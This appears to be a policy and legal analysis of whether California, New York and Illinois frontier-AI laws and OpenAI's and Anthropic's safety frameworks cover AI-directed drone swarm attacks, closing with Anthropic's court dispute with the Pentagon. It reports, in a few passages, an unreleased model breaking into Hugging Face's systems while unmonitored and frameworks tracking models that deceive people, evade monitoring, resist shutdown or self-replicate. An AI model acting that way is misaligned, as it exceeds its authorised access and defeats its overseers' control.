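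New York's original law covered some distilled models. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, it defined distillation as training a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. A program that only spots targets would hardly meet that definition, so even the original law would probably not have covered the drones in this case.

A lawful swarm attack by the US military would be excluded as lawful federal activity. That exclusion was a late addition to SB 53, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The crime clause would probably not apply anyway, because lawful killing in war isn't murder.

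The disagreement would be over the word "lawful". If the drones attacked civilians in violation of the laws of war, the exclusion would not protect the developer, but a state court might be very reluctant to rule on a military operation. The exclusion covers only the federal government, so an allied army that used the same model would have to argue instead that its attack wasn't murder. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

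A drone swarm could realistically meet the damage threshold without hurting anyone. Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 probably did more than $1 billion in damage. But if a frontier model directed a swarm with no human oversight and the swarm hit only empty aircraft, the attack would fall outside the crime clause, because destroying property isn't murder, assault, extortion or theft.

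That conclusion could reverse if the agent also attacked a guard or hacked into the airfield's defences, because it would then have committed an assault or a cyberattack in the same incident. The definition requires the damage to arise from an incident that involves the listed conduct, but it doesn't clearly require the conduct itself to cause the damage. On a literal reading, an assault on one guard could therefore make the $2 billion in damage count. A developer would argue that legislators can't have meant the outcome to depend on whether the agent also attacked a guard.

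Drones with a chemical payload are a means of releasing a chemical weapon, so the CBRN clause can apply even if the group directs the whole attack itself. Expert advice on making or spreading the agent would clearly count. Writing software that only flies the drones is a more doubtful case, because a lawyer could call it either help with the weapon's release or ordinary programming that happens to be part of a chemical attack.

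The same control software could thus meet the definition if the drones carry a chemical but not if they carry explosives, even if the model contained no information about either. Injuries also matter more in a chemical attack, because it can pass the threshold with few deaths, as the Tokyo attack would have done.

### New York's amended law

New York adopted the same definition by amending an earlier law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The original law defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The amended version lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 people.

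California had made the same change before passing SB 53. An earlier draft defined catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

New York's amendment lowered the casualty threshold. An attack that killed 60 people and seriously injured 20 would have been too small for the original law but is large enough for the amended one. The amendment also shortened the list of crimes that count. The original bill, as published by the New York State Senate, covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding and abetting one. Deliberately destroying aircraft would have qualified if a frontier model had done it without meaningful human intervention, but it probably doesn't under the amended law.

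Under the original law, harm by "an intervening human actor", such as the group in the chatbot case, counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer would have had good arguments against all three conditions if its chatbot had written software for people the developer knew nothing about.

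The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops that rule and instead preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible. This is vaguer than the old test and leaves more for a court to decide.

*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Each of the six attacks should therefore meet both states' definitions or neither, although the states' criminal laws differ. In California, for example, an attempt to injure someone can be assault, while New York generally requires an actual injury. If drones attacking an airfield narrowly missed a guard, the attack might count as a listed crime in California but not in New York.

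New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while California's SB 53 has no such explicit limit.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered swarms

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 over concerns that it could stifle innovation, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lists four kinds of critical harm that a model might cause or "materially enable":

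- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it;
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

The last item would probably have covered a large massacre by conventionally armed drones. It didn't require the model to help with any particular type of weapon, and killing hundreds of people with explosives seems as grave as killing hundreds with gas. It also didn't require the model to act on its own, so it could have applied even to the chatbot case if the chatbot's software materially enabled the attack.

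The bill never put a number on "mass casualties", so 60 deaths might not have been enough. Courts also tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. A developer could have argued that the phrase didn't cover a group of people with armed drones, because the earlier items were about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. The other side could have replied that the item on autonomous crime already included mass casualties from any kind of weapon, so the list did cover some harm by conventional means.

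Readers had a similar argument about the clause at the time, in the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, an online post explaining the bill. One thought courts could easily stretch the words "other grave harms" to cover situations the bill's supporters didn't have in mind. Another was confident that judges would stick to the text. An open-ended clause can cover a weapon that legislators didn't foresee, but it leaves developers unsure what they have to guard against.

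SB 1047 would also have treated the $2 billion of aircraft differently. It counted property damage from a much wider range of crimes, set the threshold at $500 million, and covered AI acting with "limited" human oversight, whereas SB 53 covers only AI acting with no meaningful oversight. An agent that destroyed the aircraft with little supervision would probably have met SB 1047's definition.

Even SB 1047, California's most ambitious bill, would not have covered the small vision model. It applied only to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and to certain modified versions of them. A drone that carried its own specialised software would have fallen under the bill only if a covered model had materially helped someone to build it.

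### Other states and Congress

Illinois has since passed a third similar law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The version on the Illinois General Assembly's website has the same three kinds of conduct and the same exclusions, so the same attacks among the six would meet its definition.

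*Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the think tank AEI, lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with laws on the safety of frontier AI.

Congress could override all three. In 2025 it dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but members of both chambers have since drafted new proposals. A House draft from June 2026 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

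A Senate draft goes further. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. No public report shows that Congress had passed either proposal by early December. Until it does, the state definitions remain in force, though SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

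### What the laws require

A model that poses a catastrophic risk under these laws can stay on the market. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information and report to the state. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. About every three months, they must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

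None of this gives the state power to stop a release. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the original RAISE Act had a similar ban until it was amended. New York does bar large developers from operating there without a current disclosure statement, but that requirement covers paperwork and fees and doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is.

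Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states require a report to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but some others have a much lower threshold. A developer must report any death or injury that results from unauthorised access to a frontier model or from the developer losing control of one.

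Suppose a gang stole a frontier model and used it to plan a drone attack that killed two people. The attack would be far too small to meet the definition of catastrophic risk, and explosives aren't on the list of weapons. The developer would probably still have to report the theft, because it led to deaths. If the gang had instead paid for a subscription and killed 60 people, the developer might have nothing to report.

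The penalties are modest for companies of this size. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to find out whether companies comply. Illinois tries to address this by requiring yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

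California's legislators would have to amend SB 53 to bring conventionally armed swarms within it. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but that review doesn't cover the list of dangerous conduct. New York's new AI office has more room to raise the issue because its annual reports, which begin in 2028, must include any changes it recommends to the law.

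Developers can cover risks outside the definition in their own frameworks, and SB 53 makes a large developer liable if it doesn't follow its framework. A company that had promised to withhold any model able to direct an armed swarm might therefore violate the law by releasing such a model. But SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. If a conventional swarm isn't a catastrophic risk, the company could argue that its promise was never part of the framework the state can enforce.

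## Whether AI developers' safety frameworks cover swarm attacks

OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what they do when they find one. Neither company lists armed drones, explosives or any other conventional weapon among the dangers it tests for. The frameworks still cover some swarm attacks, for example if the drones carry a chemical weapon, but they mostly don't cover swarms with ordinary explosives, however many people those could kill.

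METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks for AI developers in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. In 2025 these five companies' frameworks all covered cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and all but Meta's also covered either AI that acts autonomously or AI that automates AI research.

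Companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its framework that took effect between February and May 2026, and another followed in July. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new kind of capability level to its framework in April 2026.

### Two frameworks per company

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one framework for complying with laws such as California's SB 53 and another for the risks they consider most serious.

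OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's framework for complying with SB 53. It uses the law's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's summary leaves out. The omission probably doesn't change what the framework covers, because OpenAI also says it covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them.

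OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a much higher threshold. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves SB 53's definition to a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic says covers four areas.

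The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar list. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, and OpenAI's framework for complying with the Act uses the same four. Signatories must also look for other risks to public safety and security. They could decide to assess drone swarms as one of these, but the code doesn't single them out.

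| Framework | Level of harm | Risks covered | Conventional weapons or drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Not a category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Cyberattacks; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Not a category, but "loss of control" includes killing by a model acting autonomously |
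| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | No number | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Mentions "weapons development" but doesn't test for it |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | For compliance with SB 53 | Cyberattacks; CBRN; AI sabotage; loss of control | Not one of the four areas |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | No number | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Not one of the four risks |

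Both of OpenAI's frameworks may change soon. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the framework two weeks later to rate its new model, Astra.

### Severe enough, and in a listed domain

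A developer tests for a danger only if the possible harm is severe enough and the capability behind it belongs to a domain on the company's list. A swarm that could kill a hundred thousand people with explosives easily meets the severity condition, but the capability behind it is not in a listed domain.

The second gate matters because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each domain on the list, and a model that reaches either one must have safeguards. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If it reaches "Critical", safeguards must be in place even during development.

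OpenAI paused work on the Astra model in August 2026 after finding that it might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to Constantin, the company also stopped about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release. An equal ability to coordinate armed drones would not have required a pause under OpenAI's framework, which has no threshold for that ability.

The casualty threshold also differs greatly between the two kinds of framework. "Thousands" presumably means at least 2,000 people, about forty times the legal threshold. At one death per ten drones, killing 2,000 people would take 20,000 drones.

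OpenAI also counts grave injuries, so an attack could meet its threshold with fewer drones. By April 2025, short-range drones in Ukraine had injured nearly seven civilians for every one they killed. If a third of those injuries were grave, an attack that killed about 620 people would also gravely injure nearly 1,400, for a combined total of about 2,000. At the same rate of deaths per drone, that would take around 6,200 drones.

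Drones are much further from OpenAI's threshold for economic damage, which is "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Ukraine put the damage from its attack on Russian bombers at $7 billion. Even if that is right, it is less than 4% of $200 billion, the lowest figure the threshold could mean.

The next table applies both gates to six hypothetical attacks. "Legal line" refers only to the size of the harm, although SB 53 also has other conditions.

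| Attack | Passes the legal line? | Severe by the Preparedness Framework? | In a listed domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones with explosives kill 60 people, using software a chatbot wrote | Yes | No | No |
| The same, with 3,000 deaths | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI agent picks the victims itself and kills 3,000 | Yes | Yes | Only in the framework for the law |
| Attackers use a model to hack an army's drones and kill 3,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a cyberattack |
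| Drones spread a chemical agent that kills 3,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a chemical weapon |
| Drones destroy $2 billion worth of aircraft | Yes | No | No |

The second attack is the clearest gap in coverage. It is severe by OpenAI's own standard, but neither of the company's frameworks would lead OpenAI to test whether a model could help with such an attack.

OpenAI mentions a lone actor hacking military systems when it describes the worst cyber risks. Those systems would include an army's drones, so OpenAI's testing covers a group that takes control of someone else's swarm, but not one that builds its own.

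The agent in the third attack falls under the legal framework because OpenAI's definition of "loss of control", which closely follows SB 53, includes any autonomous conduct that would be murder if a human did it. But the levels OpenAI uses to grade loss of control are based on abilities such as completing long software projects, deceiving people and evading monitoring. They don't measure whether a model could direct weapons, so they mostly miss this kind of attack. OpenAI also calls most of these levels exploratory.

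The nearest match in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one of its "research categories", which are capabilities that OpenAI studies but doesn't fully track. This category covers a model that can survive and copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. It would include an escaped model that organised its own drone attack, but not an obedient model that organised one for a terrorist, unless that model could also survive and spread by itself.

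### Anthropic's mention of weapons development

Anthropic comes closer to naming swarms. One of its four capability thresholds concerns AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Work on armed drone swarms falls within at least two of those fields.

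For now, though, Anthropic evaluates its models only on AI research. It gives three reasons: AI research probably suits current models best, it is easier to assess than the other fields, and automating it could bring on all the other threats very quickly. The last is a good reason to test AI research first but a less persuasive reason to test nothing else, because a model might be useful for weapons work without speeding up AI research much.

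The threshold is also too high to cover AI help for a small group. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automated research. A model could solve a small group's drone coordination problems long before either happened. The threshold is better suited to the risk that a state could use AI to design much better weapons.

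### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability under its Preparedness Framework only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm. This is a low standard, so swarm attacks meet it. A model that writes good software could make it easier for a small group to get drones to coordinate, or the model could direct the attack itself.

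Swarms also meet the last criterion, which requires harm to be immediate or irreversible, because deaths from explosives are both.

The severity of a swarm attack depends on the attacker. A state with hundreds of thousands of drones could probably kill or gravely injure thousands of people in an unprotected city. The largest well-documented drone attack by a group other than a national army used 29 drones.

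A risk is measurable only if it is possible to test for capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Testing whether a model can write drone software is easy, but the score might be a poor measure of the danger, because even excellent software would not let an attacker with twenty drones launch a larger swarm.

The same objection applies to biology to some extent, because someone with perfect advice may still fail in the laboratory. But Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons, so a test of expertise measures the most important factor. For a drone attack, the main barrier may instead be getting thousands of drones and launching them unnoticed.

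The remaining criterion, "net new", is the hardest for swarms to meet. An outcome is net new if the same kind of attacker could not achieve it at the same scale and cost without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests the tools available in 2021 as a baseline. If Russell's 2021 estimate of what a crash programme could achieve was right, a swarm of ten thousand drones is not net new for a rich state.

A drone swarm massacre might be a new outcome if a small group carried it out, since a dozen people couldn't have afforded to use ten thousand coordinated drones in 2021. But much of what has changed since then has little to do with frontier models. Drones have become cheaper, and small recognition programs can run on the drones themselves. If those changes would be enough for a massacre, frontier AI is not the reason the outcome is new.

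| Criterion | A state with tens of thousands of drones | A small group with a model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, if it can get the drones |
| Measurable | Poorly | Partly |
| Severe | Yes | Doubtful |
| Net new | Probably not | Only if the model made the difference |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes |

Neither attacker clearly meets all five criteria. The state can do severe harm but probably doesn't need frontier AI to do it, and the small group needs the AI but lacks the drones. It would be a mistake to combine the severity of the state's attack with the newness of the small group's. The attacker most likely to have both is a proxy force whose sponsor has given it thousands of drones but no software good enough to run them without pilots. That is possible, though a sponsor able to supply the drones could probably supply the software as well.

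### Whether to add swarms to the list

Swarms are worth tracking because of the possible scale of an attack and because governments control drones much less tightly than they control the materials for nuclear weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, the main international agreement on exporting drones, mostly restricts those that can fly at least 300 kilometres. Small drones have a much shorter range, and their parts have millions of civilian buyers. If an attacker can buy the hardware, getting the software may be one of the few remaining obstacles, and AI developers are well placed to maintain that obstacle.

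OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons in a research category. It explains in its legal compliance framework that building one takes fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge. Without these, a would-be nuclear terrorist could not build a weapon even with a very helpful model. That argument is weaker for drones because shops sell them, although ten thousand are much harder to buy discreetly than one.

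Models have also become much better at the relevant work. OpenAI says Astra, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Controlling drones takes a different skill, but a model that can exploit such flaws would probably not have much trouble with ordinary robotics software.

Developers can also misjudge their own models. While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model at the time because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do. A company that doesn't test for a capability is relying on a guess about how strong it is.

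The best argument against tracking swarms in safety frameworks is that frontier models may make little difference to swarm attacks. People chose the targets in nearly all of the deadliest drone attacks so far. Drones that find their own targets use small, specialised programs, which an AI company's safeguards wouldn't affect. The Ukrainian company Swarmer and its rivals wrote their coordination software for ordinary military customers. If lack of knowledge isn't what stops attackers, preventing a chatbot from providing it will save few lives.

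Supporters of tracking could answer that this is an empirical claim, and that a company can't know whether its models would help without testing them. This argument has some merit, but it would also justify tests for almost any weapon, including truck bombs, and no company can test for everything.

Existing defences and police work reduce the danger of swarm attacks, but they are a weaker argument for leaving these attacks out of safety frameworks. Most cities are poorly defended against small drones. Police also look for people who make chemical weapons, and few people think this makes it pointless to test AI models for chemical weapons risks.

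Developers have limited capacity for testing. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category but concentrates on biological tests, because it considers biological weapons potentially more severe, and it uses the results to judge the whole category. Anthropic also says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Safeguards take computing power too, and OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing they need.

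Safeguards against help with swarms would also hinder legitimate work. Farmers, rescue services and light-show companies all use groups of drones, and much of the software is the same whatever the drones carry. Cybersecurity has the same problem, since a flaw that an attacker could exploit is also one that a defender needs to fix. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks anyway, so the problem doesn't rule out covering swarms, though it is a drawback of doing so.

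The case for making swarms a fully tracked category is weak at present, but the case for a research category is reasonably good. A research category commits OpenAI to develop a threat model, work towards rigorous tests and share summaries of its findings where it can. This work would address the two criteria that swarms are least certain to meet. A useful study could have two groups do harmless coordination tasks in a simulator, one with a model's help and the other with only older tools, and compare their results. If the model made little difference, OpenAI could justifiably drop the subject.

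Such a category would still be voluntary. OpenAI designates a different document as its framework under SB 53, so California probably couldn't penalise the company for neglecting a promise it made only in the Preparedness Framework.

### Rules on use

Developers also have usage policies, which restrict what customers may do with a model and are much broader than the safety frameworks. OpenAI's policies forbid using its services to develop, acquire or use weapons, explicitly including conventional weapons. Anthropic's policy also prohibits designing weapons. Asking either company's chatbot for help with an armed swarm would therefore break the company's rules, whether or not its safety framework covers swarm attacks.

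A ban on use doesn't require the company to find out how much help its model could give. Without knowing that, it can't easily tell how strong its safeguards need to be. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic maintains special classifiers to guard the model, tests whether people can get round them, and pays outsiders who find weaknesses. It commits to that level of protection because its framework identifies those weapons as a catastrophic risk. A ban on designing other weapons may have much weaker enforcement.

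OpenAI has moved a risk from its safety framework to its other policies before. In 2025, it removed persuasion, the danger that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale, from the Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead address persuasion through guidelines for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. A year later, OpenAI included a similar risk, harmful manipulation, in the framework it wrote to comply with the law. Even there, it says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

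The same could be true of drone swarms. A person planning an attack would probably have to ask a model many questions over weeks, which gives the company running it a chance to notice. But a careful attacker could present the project as agriculture or search and rescue, and nobody monitors a model that someone runs on their own computer.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most important dispute over a usage rule so far concerns fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

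Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, based on a later court opinion, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic says the decision cost it billions of dollars in business. It argues that AI is not yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons,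 as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

Two courts have reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of the laws, along with the wider bans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) says of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lin found the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it.

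On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working, and the majority held that the company's motives don't matter. Anthropic said it couldn't switch Claude off remotely. The judges replied that the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions for ever.

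Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was about sabotage and deception and didn't extend to a supplier that openly enforces limits on how customers may use its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same treatment.

Anthropic's framework has no test of what Claude could do with weapons, so its ban did not rest on one. The company and the Pentagon were arguing about a contract term and about how far anyone should trust AI with the decision to kill. The ban binds only customers who agree to it. The ruling does not force Anthropic to lift the ban, but the military can buy from a competitor that doesn't have one.

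The majority treated limits built into a model as a possible danger to military operations. A developer that added swarms to its framework, trained its models to refuse work on them, and sold those models to the Pentagon might therefore face the same accusation. It could avoid this by giving approved customers a version with fewer restrictions and keeping the restrictions for everyone else, including the small groups that Russell worries about. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

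The case is still open. Anthropic has asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In late November, Morse thought they probably would, because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).
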